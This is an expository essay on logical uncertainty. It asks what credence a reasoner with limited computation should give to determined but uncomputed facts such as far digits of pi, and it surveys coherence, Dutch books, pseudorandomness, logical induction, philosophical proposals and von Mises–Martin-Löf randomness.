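# What a reasoner with limited computation should believe about hard-to-compute sequences

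## Why does a hard-to-compute sequence trouble probability theory?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that a person's knowledge already settles but that the person has not worked out. A standard example is whether the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7. The digit has a definite value, and mathematicians have known for centuries how to compute pi to any length, yet one chance in ten seems the sensible answer. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, starts from this example and points out that the answer is odd. The digit was not drawn at random, and nobody has proved that pi is normal in base ten (roughly, that every digit and every block of digits appears as often in the long run as it would in random digits).

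Computing the 10^100th digit of pi by working through all the digits before it is not feasible. A machine that did 10^18 steps a second, and needed only one step for each digit, would take 10^82 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. There might be a shortcut. According to *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), which treats remote digits of pi as a canonical example, there is no known result on whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than chance in less than O(n) time, meaning time that grows in proportion to n.

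A reasoner's credence in a statement is the probability it gives to that statement, so the one in ten is a credence of 0.1 in "the digit is a 7". A bounded reasoner is one that must state its credences within a fixed limit on computing time, which can be a flat number of steps or a rule that allows more steps for later questions. A hard sequence is one whose terms have determined values that the reasoner cannot compute within its limit. Whether a sequence is hard therefore depends on the reasoner. A laptop can easily compute the 87,653rd digit of pi, but a person working by hand for an afternoon cannot.

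That digit comes from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which uses it to separate two ways of being unsure what a computer will output. In the first, the output depends on a coin toss that nobody in the room saw, so thinking doesn't help and someone has to look at the coin. In the second, the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit is even, and the people in the room know the program but haven't run it. In that case, thinking alone can and should change their credences.

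Credences change in the same way in Yuan's other example, where a reasoner considers whether some complicated number N near 10^100 is prime. Before any divisibility tests, the prime number theorem suggests a credence of about 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230. Noticing that N is odd rules out half the candidates, none of them prime, so the credence doubles to about 1 in 115. Checking that N is not divisible by 3 raises it to about 1 in 77. The credence changes without any new observations, even though whether N is prime was fixed from the start.

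### What coherence requires

This is sensible behaviour, and the standard theory of probability has no room for it. The central notion of that theory, as applied to belief, is coherence: the agreement of a set of credences with the laws of probability and with the logical relations among the statements. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, define it by three conditions on a function P that gives every statement a number from 0 to 1:

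1. P(A) = 1 for every provable A.
2. P(A) = 0 for every disprovable A.
3. P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B) for all A and B.

The third condition only requires credences to add up correctly, and someone who gives each value of the far digit a credence of 0.1 can satisfy it easily. Let A be "the digit is odd" and B be "the digit is a prime number". The odd primes among the digits are 3, 5 and 7, so "A and B" gets 0.3. The other odd digits are 1 and 9, so "A and not-B" gets 0.2. The sum is 0.5, which is the credence A should get because five of the ten digits are odd.

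The other two conditions do the damage, and it takes two steps.

First, for any n, a program can compute the nth digit of pi and stop. Each step of the run follows from the previous one by the rules of arithmetic, so the full record of the run amounts to a proof of what the digit is. The statement "the nth digit is a 7" is therefore provable if the digit is a 7 and disprovable if it is anything else.

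Second, condition 1 or condition 2 now applies, and P is 1 or 0.

The same two steps apply to every term of every computable yes-or-no sequence, whether or not it involves pi and however long the proof is. Each term must get a credence of 0 or 1, so a credence of 1/10 is incoherent for all of them.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues reach the same result through implication, which makes it look even stranger. If A implies B, then "A and not-B" is disprovable and gets probability 0, so by condition 3, P(A) = P(A and B), which can't exceed P(B). A coherent reasoner therefore can't be more confident of a statement than of its consequences. If the digit is in fact a 7, that fact is provable, and any statement implies a provable one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A coherent reasoner must then be at least as sure of this far digit of pi as of 1 + 1 = 2.

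Of the ten statements "the digit is a 0" to "the digit is a 9", coherence requires credence 1 in the true one and credence 0 in the other nine, so guessing is not a reliable way to be coherent. Anyone who could produce coherent credences within a time limit could therefore read the digits off them within that limit, and the sequence would not be hard to compute. Approximating the credences doesn't avoid the problem, because knowing a credence to within 0.4 is enough to tell whether it is 0 or 1.

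A coherent reasoner can still be uncertain about statements that the axioms leave open. Yuan gives a theorem, which he believes is due to Haim Gaifman, that coherent credences correspond to a probability distribution over the models of the axioms (the mathematical structures in which all the axioms hold). The credence in a statement is the probability that it is true in a model drawn from that distribution. A provable statement is true in every model, so a coherent reasoner is certain of it. The models of arithmetic differ on many statements, but the 10^100th digit of pi is the same in all of them.

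For the digits of pi, time is the only obstacle, because a program given enough of it could compute the coherent probabilities. For the whole language of arithmetic, no amount of time is enough. *Embedded Agency* (2019) states that no computable distribution can assign probabilities consistently with a sufficiently rich theory. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines how severe this failure is, starting from Hilary Putnam's requirements that the language be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and that the probabilities be accessible in some sense. It shows that in an established framework due to Gaifman and Marc Snir, which gives every arithmetical truth probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, so no program can compute them. A formula that defined them would also define arithmetical truth, which a theorem of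 Tarski's rules out. If truth is replaced by provability, definable probabilities exist, but computable ones still don't.

### Logical omniscience and the bookmaker

Logical omniscience is the assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Conditions 1 and 2 build in this assumption. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, explains that people accepted it readily because it does no harm in the problems to which they first applied the theory. Someone choosing between two hypotheses about a coin, on the evidence of twenty tosses, can easily see how all the statements are logically related. His counterexample is a first-year logic student who meets the formula "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p", known as Peirce's law, and works through its four-row truth table. The student begins unsure, grows more confident with each row that comes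 out true, and is certain at the end. Nobody would call that irrational, yet a coherent student would have been certain before starting the table.

The complaint is old. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues find it in I. J. Good's work of 1950, and the philosopher Hacking begins a paper on the problem with a passage about pi from the statistician L. J. Savage. Savage observed that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi could comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. If $10 is at stake and the machine time costs $500, a person who complies loses at least $490.

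The main reason not to drop the first two conditions is an argument about bets, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It begins by tying credences to prices. In Pettigrew's version, someone with credence 0.7 in rain tomorrow should be willing to pay any amount under $7 for a bet that returns $10 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the reasoner's own credences, that together lose the reasoner money whatever happens.

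The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a two-bet example that also applies to the digits of pi. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.51 in both "the far digit is even" and "the far digit is not even". A bookmaker sells it a bet on each statement for 51 cents, and each bet pays $1 if it wins. The reasoner pays $1.02 in total and gets back $1.00, because exactly one bet will win, so it loses 2 cents whatever the digit is.

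That is clearly a fault in the reasoner. But a reasoner can also be exploited with credences that look fine, such as 0.1 that the digit is a 7 and 0.9 that it is not. These add up to 1, and a bookmaker who knows no more than the reasoner can't make a sure profit from them, but a bookmaker who has computed the digit can. If it is a 4, he charges the reasoner 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and the reasoner loses the 10 cents in every logically possible world. If it is a 7, he buys the same bet from the reasoner for 10 cents and collects $1. Either way, the single bet is a Dutch book. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues credit Ellery Eells (1990) with the observation that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the other person doesn't to run a Dutch book against them.

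The same criticism thus applies to two different reasoners. The one who assigned 0.51 twice could have found the mistake in a second, without knowing anything about the digit, but the one who assigned 0.1 and 0.9 could have found it only by doing the computation that was out of reach. The argument's conclusion depends on which possibilities count under "whatever happens", and several philosophers have replied by including those that the reasoner has not yet ruled out.

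### Determined, and random as far as anyone can tell

None of this explains why the credence should be 1/10 rather than, say, 1/3. A natural explanation is that the far digits behave like random digits for anyone who can't compute them. Manuel Blum, Silvio Micali and Andrew Yao developed a precise notion of this kind in cryptography. A sequence is pseudorandom if it is determined but no test within a stated computing limit can distinguish it from coin flips.

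Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability*, explains the idea with a short, fast program that takes a seed of 1,000 bits and stretches it into an output of 10^10 bits. There are 2^1000 seeds, about 10^301, so the program can produce at most that many outputs. There are 2^(10^10) strings of the output's length, and the program misses practically all of them. One would expect its outputs to stick out. To see whether they do, take any quick test, that is, any fast program that reads a string of 10^10 bits and answers yes or no, and work out two ratios:

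- the share of *all* strings of that length for which the answer is yes;
- the share of *seeds* whose output gets a yes.

The stretching program is a pseudorandom generator if the two ratios are very close for every quick test. For instance, a test could answer yes when the compression program gzip shrinks the string noticeably. Gzip noticeably shrinks almost no strings, so almost no seeds of a pseudorandom generator give an output that it shrinks, even though every output has a very short description (the seed plus the program).

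Suppose a quick rule could predict each next bit of the generator's output from the earlier ones and be right 60% of the time. Then counting the rule's correct guesses and answering yes if they exceed 55% would be a quick test. The answer would be yes for most of the generator's outputs but for almost no coin-flip strings, where any rule is right about half the time. With a true generator, no quick test can have such different rates of yes answers, so no such rule exists. A bounded reasoner who gives each next bit a credence of 1/2 is therefore doing about as well as it can.

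The restriction to quick tests is essential, because a slow test can identify every output. It runs the generator on every seed and answers yes if any output matches the string, which takes about 10^301 runs. Someone who holds the seed needs only one run, and should have credence 0 or 1 in each bit to which everyone else gives 1/2. As Shen puts it, randomness may be "in the eye of the beholder".

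Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. The proof assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to undo, and most people in the field believe these exist but cannot prove it. Pi is also a single public sequence rather than the output of a generator with a secret seed, so the corresponding claim about pi is that no program within the time limit can predict its far digits with better than one-in-ten accuracy. This is a conjecture too, and a proof that pi is normal would not establish it. The number 0.123456789101112…, formed by writing the whole numbers in order, is normal in base ten, yet a little arithmetic gives any digit from its position, so a reasoner who can do that arithmetic should not settle for a credence of 1/10 in a far digit.

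### Why the problem concerns whole sequences

The 10^100th digit alone can't show whether a program's credences are any good, but a long run of digits can. Suppose the penalty for a credence is the square of its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If the digit turns out to be a 4, a credence of 0.1 in "the digit is a 7" gets a penalty of 0.01, while a baseless credence of 0 gets none. On a single digit, the credence of 0 will usually do better. Over a long run in which a tenth of the digits are 7s, however, a credence of 0.1 gets an average penalty of 0.09 (0.81 on a tenth of the digits and 0.01 on the rest), compared with 0.1 for a credence of 0 and 0.25 for a credence of 1/2.

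A more basic difficulty is that any single term stops being hard if the program may run long enough. A program that only searches through all possible proofs will eventually reach the 10^100th digit and output the correct 0 or 1. If we judge the program only by its final answer to a fixed question, it is flawless. But this test ignores any estimates the program gave before it found the answer, and those are what we wanted to evaluate.

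Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues deal with this by making the questions harder as the time limit grows. They number all the statements of a formal language, require the program to answer question N within a time that depends on N, and look at its credences along an infinite sequence of questions. Their test case is the statement "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1", where n is the number of arrows. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, and each further arrow means repeating the operation before it. With one arrow the number is 3^3 = 27, and with two it is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. With three it is a tower of 3s with 7,625,597,484,987 levels, each 3 being the exponent of the one below. The first two statements are false, since the leading digits are 2 and 7. The researchers think it unlikely that anyone will ever know whether the third is true. Even if the time limit is as large as 3↑ᵏN, for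 a fixed number of arrows k, the numbers eventually outgrow it because n keeps increasing.

These numbers are all powers of 3, and the proportion of powers of 3 whose first digit is 1 is log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30103. A program passes the test if its credences approach 0.30103 as n grows. This target is right only if no quick rule can select terms with a different frequency. The paper defines this assumption precisely and calls it an "irreducible pattern".

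A program can pass by simply printing 0.30103 for these questions, so the paper sets a harder goal, which is a single program that finds the right value on every sequence of this kind without being told it beforehand. A program can also print nonsense for the first trillion questions and still meet the standard, because only the limit counts. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees for their own, later method hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they take effect.

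## Can a settled mathematical fact have a right probability?

Savage ended his remark about betting on a remote digit of pi by asking whether the theory could make "allowance within it for the cost of thinking" or whether that would lead to paradox, as he suspected but could not show. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) traces the difficulty to the states, or ways the world might be, to which a probability model assigns probabilities. A coin lands heads in some states and tails in others, but a digit of pi has the same value in all of them, so the model gives that value probability 1.

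Restricting probability to physical events doesn't avoid the problem. In an example from the same work, a point lands at random inside a circle, and the probability that it lands in the largest square that fits inside the circle is 2/π. A statistician who knows pi only as 3.14159… can work out that this probability starts 0.6366 and that the next digit is a 1 or a 2. She can't tell whether 63.662 cents is a good price for a bet that pays $1 if the point lands in the square. The price is very slightly too high, but she would need another digit of pi to know that.

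### Coherence with what the reasoner has worked out

Hacking replied in 1967 that a possibility should count until the person has ruled it out. Coherence then requires certainty only about what the person knows. Someone can know A, and know that A implies B, without yet knowing B, because drawing the inference is a further step. A person who hasn't computed the far digit of pi still has ten possibilities open, so a credence of 1/10 in each is coherent, and they don't have to compute the digit to be rational. If they do compute it and find a 4, they rule out the other nine possibilities.

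The drawback of this view is that it makes coherence very easy to achieve, and easier still for a reasoner that thinks less. Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what is left of the distinction between coherent and incoherent credences if each person decides which possibilities to count. The reasoner that gave 0.51 both to "the far digit is even" and to "the far digit is not even" seems to pass Hacking's test, as long as it has never noticed that exactly one of these must be true, but it still loses money to the bookmaker.

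Daniel Garber's 1983 reply kept more of the logic. His example was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known since the nineteenth century to shift slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein discovered that general relativity implies the right figure, but a coherent reasoner would have known about this implication from the start. Garber therefore treated "T implies E", where T is a theory and E is the evidence, as a separate statement with no inner structure, which a reasoner can doubt and later learn. One rule connects this statement to T and E by giving credence 0 to the combination "T is true, T implies E, and E is false".

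Let T be the axioms of arithmetic, which the reasoner accepts with credence 1, and suppose it gives credence 0.1 to "T implies that the far digit is d" for each d from 0 to 9. By Garber's rule, its credence in each value must be at least 0.1. If the reasoner also knows that the digit has only one value, its ten credences can't sum to more than 1, so each must be exactly 0.1. When the computation finishes, the reasoner learns "T implies that the far digit is 4", and its credence in 4 rises to 1.

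But Garber's reasoner must still see at once everything that follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, have an example that shows how much this is. Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a certain sentence is true. With S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is

((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

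The part before the middle "and" is true exactly when S is. The rest requires W to be true and S and W not to be true together, so S must be false. The sentence is therefore a contradiction. Garber's reasoner immediately gives it credence 0, while Watson would need a minute to work it out on paper. Two letters give only four cases to check, but a hundred letters give 2^100, or about 10^30.

The same problem is worse for the far digit. A formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can describe any finite run of a computer, using one letter for each bit of memory at each step. If the language contains these enormous formulas, Garber's reasoner already knows whether a machine that starts in a given state and follows its rules will print a 7, even though it was supposed to be able to doubt this.

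### Coherence within a small set of statements

Gaifman's 2004 proposal limits which statements must cohere, instead of limiting the type of logic. The reasoner picks a finite set of statements that it can survey, and its credences have to respect only the logical relations within that set. A set containing "the digit is even" and "the digit is not even" is easy to survey, so a credence of 0.51 in each is incoherent. A credence of 1/10 in each of the ten possible values is allowed. A set containing every line of the computation would force each credence to 0 or 1, but it would have at least 10^100 members, too many to survey.

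Why not simply demand coherence for every *obvious* logical relation, wherever it occurs? Elga and Rayo show in one line that this can't work for a single set of credences. Suppose A₁ obviously implies A₂, which obviously implies A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. Respecting an implication means having at least as much credence in the conclusion as in the premise, so

credence in A₁ ≤ credence in A₂ ≤ … ≤ credence in Aₙ.

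The credence in A₁ therefore can't exceed the credence in Aₙ, even if nobody could see directly that A₁ implies Aₙ. The run of a program that computes pi is a chain like this, so a reasoner that is certain of the starting state and never lowers its credence from one step to the next has to be certain of the final digit. If its credence in that digit is only 0.1 after 10^100 steps, it must have fallen somewhere, but the average fall is less than 10^-100 per step, too small for a bookmaker to profit from by betting on one step alone.

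Elga and Rayo respond by dropping the assumption that a person has one set of credences. In their example, two people look at a crossword clue for a six-letter word ending in MT. Both can spell "dreamt", and both would say yes if asked whether it is an English word ending in MT, but only one of them fills in the blanks. The other has the information but can't access it for this purpose. Elga and Rayo represent a state of mind as a table with a row for each kind of situation and a full, coherent set of credences in each row. A person acts on the row for the situation they are in. In each row, the words "and", "or" and "not" need to behave properly only for the sentences the person is attending to there. Every obvious step therefore appears somewhere in the table, but no single row needs to contain them all.

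In this model, thinking is a series of moves from row to row. Watson attends to "S" and "not-W", learns how "S and not-W" depends on them, and carries that information into every other row. Then he attends to the next larger piece. After enough steps, Moriarty's sentence has credence 0 in every row, and Watson declines the bet.

The model also takes the effort of thinking into account, as Savage asked. Suppose Watson starts with credence 0.3 in the sentence. Accepting at once has an expected profit of £25 (0.3 × £100, minus £5). Working it out first has an expected profit of £28.50 (0.3 × £95), because he would pay the £5 only if he were going to win. So a minute's thought is worth £3.50 to him. Similarly, if the prize for naming a far digit of pi is $10, a blind guess is worth $1 and knowing the digit $10, so nobody should spend more than $9 on the computation. This advice isn't available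 under the standard theory, where a coherent person already knows the digit and gains nothing by computing it. Elga and Rayo acknowledge the threat of a regress, since working out whether to think also takes thought, and at some point a person just has to choose.

I find two parts of the model hard to accept for pi.

 

The credences in each row cover possible worlds, and the far digit is the same in every possible world. A person who gives 0.1 to "the digit is a 7" must therefore be unsure whether that *sentence* is true, as if the doubt were about how its words work. Elga and Rayo reply that beliefs belong to the whole table, not to any one row, but a person who wonders about a digit of pi does not seem to be wondering about language. Their rule can also be too strict. In an example they credit to Sinan Dogramaci, a poker player correctly gives 4/52 to an ace, 13/52 to a heart and 1/52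 to the ace of hearts. Under the rule, the player must then give exactly 16/52 to "an ace or a heart", but a player who hasn't done that sum is hardly irrational.

All these accounts end with certainty once the calculation is done, which seems too strong because people and machines make mistakes. *Humility and Complexity* (Greco, 2025) quotes David Christensen's point that never having made an error in balancing a checkbook doesn't justify being certain that one hasn't made one now. Many philosophers would guard against such certainty with a principle called regularity, which forbids giving probability 0 to any coherent hypothesis. The usual reason is that someone who starts at 0 and learns only by updating on evidence stays at 0 whatever the evidence.

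Greco argues that only a logically omniscient reasoner could follow this principle. Nine of the ten hypotheses about the far digit contradict arithmetic, so regularity requires a nonzero probability only for the true one, and a reasoner would have to know the digit to know which one that was. There are also far too many coherent hypotheses to keep track of. In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on all large cases, and nobody expects to find one.

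In Greco's alternative, a reasoner first picks a "small world", a short list of possibilities that fits the problem, and then assigns probabilities only to those. A poker player considers the 52 standard cards and gives no probability to an opponent's holding an "earl of quills". If such a card turns up, the player needs a new model. On this view, being open-minded means being ready to change models. For the far digit of pi, the obvious small world has ten possibilities, and a reasoner would replace it if, say, two runs of the same program disagreed. Greco admits that nobody has a good theory of how to choose a small world. This gap is serious for pi, because "7 or not 7" is also a small world, and a reasoner who divides its credence equally there gives 7 a probability of 1/2.

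### Measuring incoherence instead of forbidding it

Seidenfeld and colleagues group Hacking, Garber and Gaifman together as people who loosen the rules about which statements a probability must cover. Apart from Hacking's, they find the loosened rules still too strict, since a real person's ignorance need not follow any of these boundaries. They also object that none of the three explains how to make decisions with the modified probabilities. (Elga and Rayo's table, which came later, does come with a rule for decisions.)

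Another approach uses I. J. Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who sees all the data and reports only what the statistician asked for. To learn the sixth decimal digit of pi, the assistant scatters random points over a circle and reports how many land in a certain region. The assistant knows that the region is the inscribed square, and so that the true proportion is 2/π. The statistician knows only that the region can be drawn with ruler and compass, so she can coherently treat the proportion as unknown. In the worked example, the proportion of 10^16 points that land in the region is 0.63661977236. Starting from equal credence in all proportions, she ends up more than 99.9% sure that the true proportion lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The assistant can then infer that pi lies between about 3.1415920 and 3.1415930, so its sixth decimal is a 2.

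This keeps the statistician coherent by hiding information from her, but Seidenfeld and colleagues object that she has no clear way to decide what to have hidden. The method is also hopeless for remote digits. Its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points, so each further digit takes about a hundred times as many points. Reaching the 10^100th digit would take so many points that the count itself would have about 2 × 10^100 digits.

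Their own proposal is to accept that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and to measure how incoherent it is. Rounding a set of probabilities can make them incoherent, but much less so at ten decimal places than at two. The measure divides the loss that a bookmaker can guarantee by a figure for the amounts at risk. In the version they recommend for this purpose, the degree of incoherence for a single mathematical fact equals the distance between the credence and the truth value. A credence of 0.1 in "the far digit is a 7" is incoherent to degree 0.9 if the digit is a 7, and to degree 0.1 if it isn't.

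On this treatment, doubt about pi differs in kind from doubt about a coin, because any credence strictly between 0 and 1 in a digit is incoherent to some degree, while a credence of 1/2 in heads is coherent. But the two respond to evidence in the same way. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that Bayes' rule still makes sense for someone with incoherent credences. Suppose a person gives three exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which sum to 0.9. Bayes' rule gives a price of 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67, for a bet on the third outcome against the first that is cancelled if the second happens. Using that price does not raise the person's guaranteed rate of loss.

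The statistician therefore doesn't need the assistant. She can know that the region is the inscribed square, start with a strictly incoherent spread of credences about 2/π, and update on the random points as usual. With probability 1, her credences converge to the true value and her incoherence shrinks to zero. But the theorem puts almost no limits on her starting credences, and a starting credence about a digit that nobody will ever compute will never be updated.

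### Computable is not the same as quick

A different programme builds the limits of computation into probability theory from the start. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) model a reasoner that learns from an endless stream of data. Its credences form a computable probability measure, which roughly means that a program can calculate them to any desired accuracy. Building on their earlier work, they report that the reasoner is guaranteed to converge to the truth on exactly the algorithmically random streams. These streams look typical, by the reasoner's own probabilities, under every test of a certain computable kind.

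Suppose a reasoner reads the digits of pi one by one and treats all ten digits as equally likely at every step. It gives any single infinite stream probability 0, so its credence that the whole stream is pi starts at 0 and is still 0 after a million matching digits. If it had given pi a probability of 1% at the start, two matching digits would have raised this to about 50%, and four to about 99%. From then on it would predict distant digits by computing them.

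The model does not penalise that last step, however long it takes. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild (2026) defends the same programme and says explicitly that it ignores noise and limits on time, space and memory. It requires only that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, be able to do the job eventually. He leaves out time and memory limits because they differ between people and machines, so a theory that included them would give different norms to each, while a result about what no program can do applies to everyone. He argues that if no computable reasoner can satisfy a norm, no real reasoner is obliged to.

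Modeling a reasoner as a computer program is a good way to rule out impossible demands, but it ignores how long hard sequences take to compute. A program that calculates pi and gives credence 1 to each correct digit counts as a computable reasoner, even though a very fast machine would need 10^82 seconds to reach the 10^100th digit. The model doesn't distinguish that answer from one that takes a second. By definition, some program computes every term of a hard sequence, so a theory of what is computable *in principle* gives no reason to be unsure of any of them.

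### Why 1/10 and not 1/2?

Hacking, Garber, Gaifman, and Elga and Rayo all allow a credence of 1/10 in "the far digit is a 7", but they equally allow 1/2, as long as each of the other nine values gets 1/18. Most people would call the second set of credences silly, but it is not easy to explain why.

One argument for giving each possible value of an uncomputed digit of pi a probability of 1/10 is symmetry. Nothing the reasoner knows favours one value over another, so all ten should get the same credence, and the credences must sum to 1. Someone might instead divide the possibilities into "7" and "not 7" and give each 1/2. But the same reasoning applies to every digit, so this person's ten credences would add up to 5. A bookmaker who knew nothing about pi could sell them ten bets, one on each digit, for 50 cents each. If the winning bet paid $1, the bookmaker would collect $5 and pay out $1.

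But some digits can be more common than others even when a person knows of no reason to favor any of them. Someone who knew only that the first digit of a power of 3 lies between 1 and 9 would assign a probability of 1/9, or about 0.11, to its being 1, but the actual frequency is about 0.301. Symmetry gives a good answer for pi only if its digits are about equally common. They are, as far as anyone has counted; for example, 95 of the first 1,000 decimals are 7s.

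Choosing a credence by minimizing expected loss, without appealing to frequency, is circular because calculating the expected loss already requires a credence. Under a penalty equal to the squared distance from the truth, someone with credence 1/2 in a 7 expects to lose 0.25 by stating 1/2 and 0.41 by stating 1/10, while someone with credence 1/10 expects to lose less by stating 1/10 than 1/2.

A credence of 1/10 isn't the best choice under the plain distance that Seidenfeld and colleagues use for a single fact, either. A reasoner who wants to keep the worst case small does best with 1/2, which is never more than 0.5 from the truth, while 1/10 is 0.9 away if the digit is a 7. A reasoner who wants a small average distance over many digits, a tenth of them 7s, does best with 0, which gives an average of 0.1, compared with 0.18 for 1/10.

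Betting at a range of prices gives a better reason. Suppose someone offers a reasoner a bet on each of 1,000 digits far into a sequence, 100 of which are 7s. Each bet pays $1 if the digit is a 7. The prices are spread evenly between $0 and $1 and are unrelated to the digits, and the reasoner buys each bet whose price is below its credence that the digit is a 7.

- With a credence of 1/2, it buys about 500 bets at an average of 25 cents. It pays $125, wins about 50 of them, and loses $75.
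- With a credence of 1/10, it buys about 100 bets at an average of 5 cents. It pays $5, wins about 10, and gains $5.
- With a credence of 0, it buys nothing and gains nothing.

No fixed credence does better on average here than 1/10, because a tenth of the digits are 7s. This advantage depends on the prices being unrelated to the digits. If the seller had a quick rule for finding positions where 7s are rarer than usual, and offered the cheap bets only there, a reasoner with credence 1/10 could lose money steadily even though exactly a tenth of all the digits were 7s.

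## When does an observed frequency justify a probability?

The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … has a limiting frequency of 1/2, which means that the share of 1s approaches 1/2 as more terms are counted. But 1/2 is a bad credence in "this term is a 1" for every term. The squared penalty is 0.25 each time, while a reasoner that checks whether the position is odd or even can get a penalty of zero. A reasoner with credence 1/2 is also easy to exploit. Suppose a seller charges 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the term is a 1, and offers the bet only at odd positions. The reasoner buys every one of these bets and loses them all, for a total loss of $200 over the first 1,000 terms.

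An observed frequency therefore justifies a probability only if it holds both over the whole sequence and in the parts that somebody could pick out.

### Selection rules

Richard von Mises built this requirement into his theory of probability in 1919. Bienvenu and Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, give his two axioms for a "collective", the kind of sequence to which he thought probability applies:

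1. The share of 1s among the first N terms approaches a limit p.
2. Every infinite subsequence that a selection rule picks out has the same limit p.

A selection rule decides whether to pick a term from its position and the terms before it, without looking at the term itself. "Pick the terms at prime positions" and "pick every term that follows a 1" are selection rules, but "pick the 1s" is not. The alternating sequence satisfies the first axiom but fails the second, because the rule "pick the terms at even positions" selects only 1s. Von Mises's evidence that collectives exist came from casinos, where thousands of people had tried systems for choosing when to bet and had all failed in the long run.

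The second axiom fails for nearly every sequence if any rule is allowed, because some rule picks exactly the positions that hold 1s. Such a rule is permitted because it is a fixed set of positions and doesn't use the values of the terms. In the 1930s Abraham Wald showed that the axiom can be satisfied if one first fixes a countable list of rules, meaning a list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the only rule is "pick the odd positions", his construction fills the odd positions with 0, 1, 0, 1, … and the even positions with the same pattern. The result is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …, which is half 1s overall and half 1s at the odd positions. With n rules, the terms fall into up to 2^n groups according to which rules pick them, and the terms within each group alternate between 0 and 1. For an infinite list, the construction brings in the rules one at a time.

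In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church, in *On the Concept of a Random Sequence*, proposed a natural list: all the rules that a computer program can carry out. This list is too broad for hard sequences. Some program computes every term of a hard sequence, so the list includes a rule that computes each term and picks only the 1s. That rule may need 10^82 seconds, but Church set no time limit. By his standard, no hard sequence has a stable frequency strictly between 0 and 1.

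Von Mises remarked that the fifth decimals in a table of logarithms, for the numbers from 1 to 10,000, look roughly like a collective. But logarithms are computable, so a computable rule can select just the places where the digit is 0. Bienvenu and Shen speculate that he was thinking of sequences that satisfy the second axiom only for simple rules, though they say it is hard to know what he meant.

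A bounded reasoner can reasonably assign a credence of p to every term in a sequence if the share of true terms approaches p in every infinite subsequence picked out by a rule it could run within its time limit. If such a rule picks out a subsequence with a different frequency, the reasoner should use that frequency for the terms in that subsequence.

Wald's construction shows that hard sequences with this property exist. A program can list all the quick rules by running each candidate with a time limit and treating a late answer as "don't pick". It couldn't list Church's rules this way, because no program can tell which programs always finish. Applying the construction to the list gives a computable sequence in which 1s have frequency 1/2 under every quick rule. The sequence must be hard, because a quick rule that could compute its terms could pick only the 1s, giving them frequency 1.

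### Ville's objection

The sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, … is also suspicious because the running count of 1s never exceeds that of 0s. Adding more selection rules does not rule this out. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that for any countable list of selection rules, there is a sequence that has frequency 1/2 under all of them and in which the 1s never take the lead. With a fair coin, the chance that heads has never been ahead after 10,000 tosses is about 0.8%, and it shrinks towards zero as the tosses continue.

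Someone who knew about the imbalance could profit by betting $1 on 0 every time. Their winnings would equal the lead of the 0s, which is never negative, so they would never go into debt. The lead, and so the winnings, must also grow without limit if the list contains, for each d, the rule "pick the term after every point where the lead is exactly d". Otherwise the lead would keep returning to some lowest value d, the next term would have to be a 0 each time, and the rule for that d would pick out almost entirely 0s.

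Ville concluded that a definition of randomness should use betting strategies instead of selection rules. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009) reports that he invented martingales for this purpose. A martingale is a betting strategy for someone who starts with a fixed sum, can stake any part of it on the next term at fair odds, and can't borrow. A sequence counts as random if no strategy on the list makes unlimited money from it. The best-known definition in this tradition, published by Per Martin-Löf in 1966, excludes Ville's lopsided sequences. It also keeps what von Mises wanted. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) proves that every Martin-Löf random sequence of 0s and 1s has frequency 1/2 and that selecting terms by Church's rules doesn't change that frequency.

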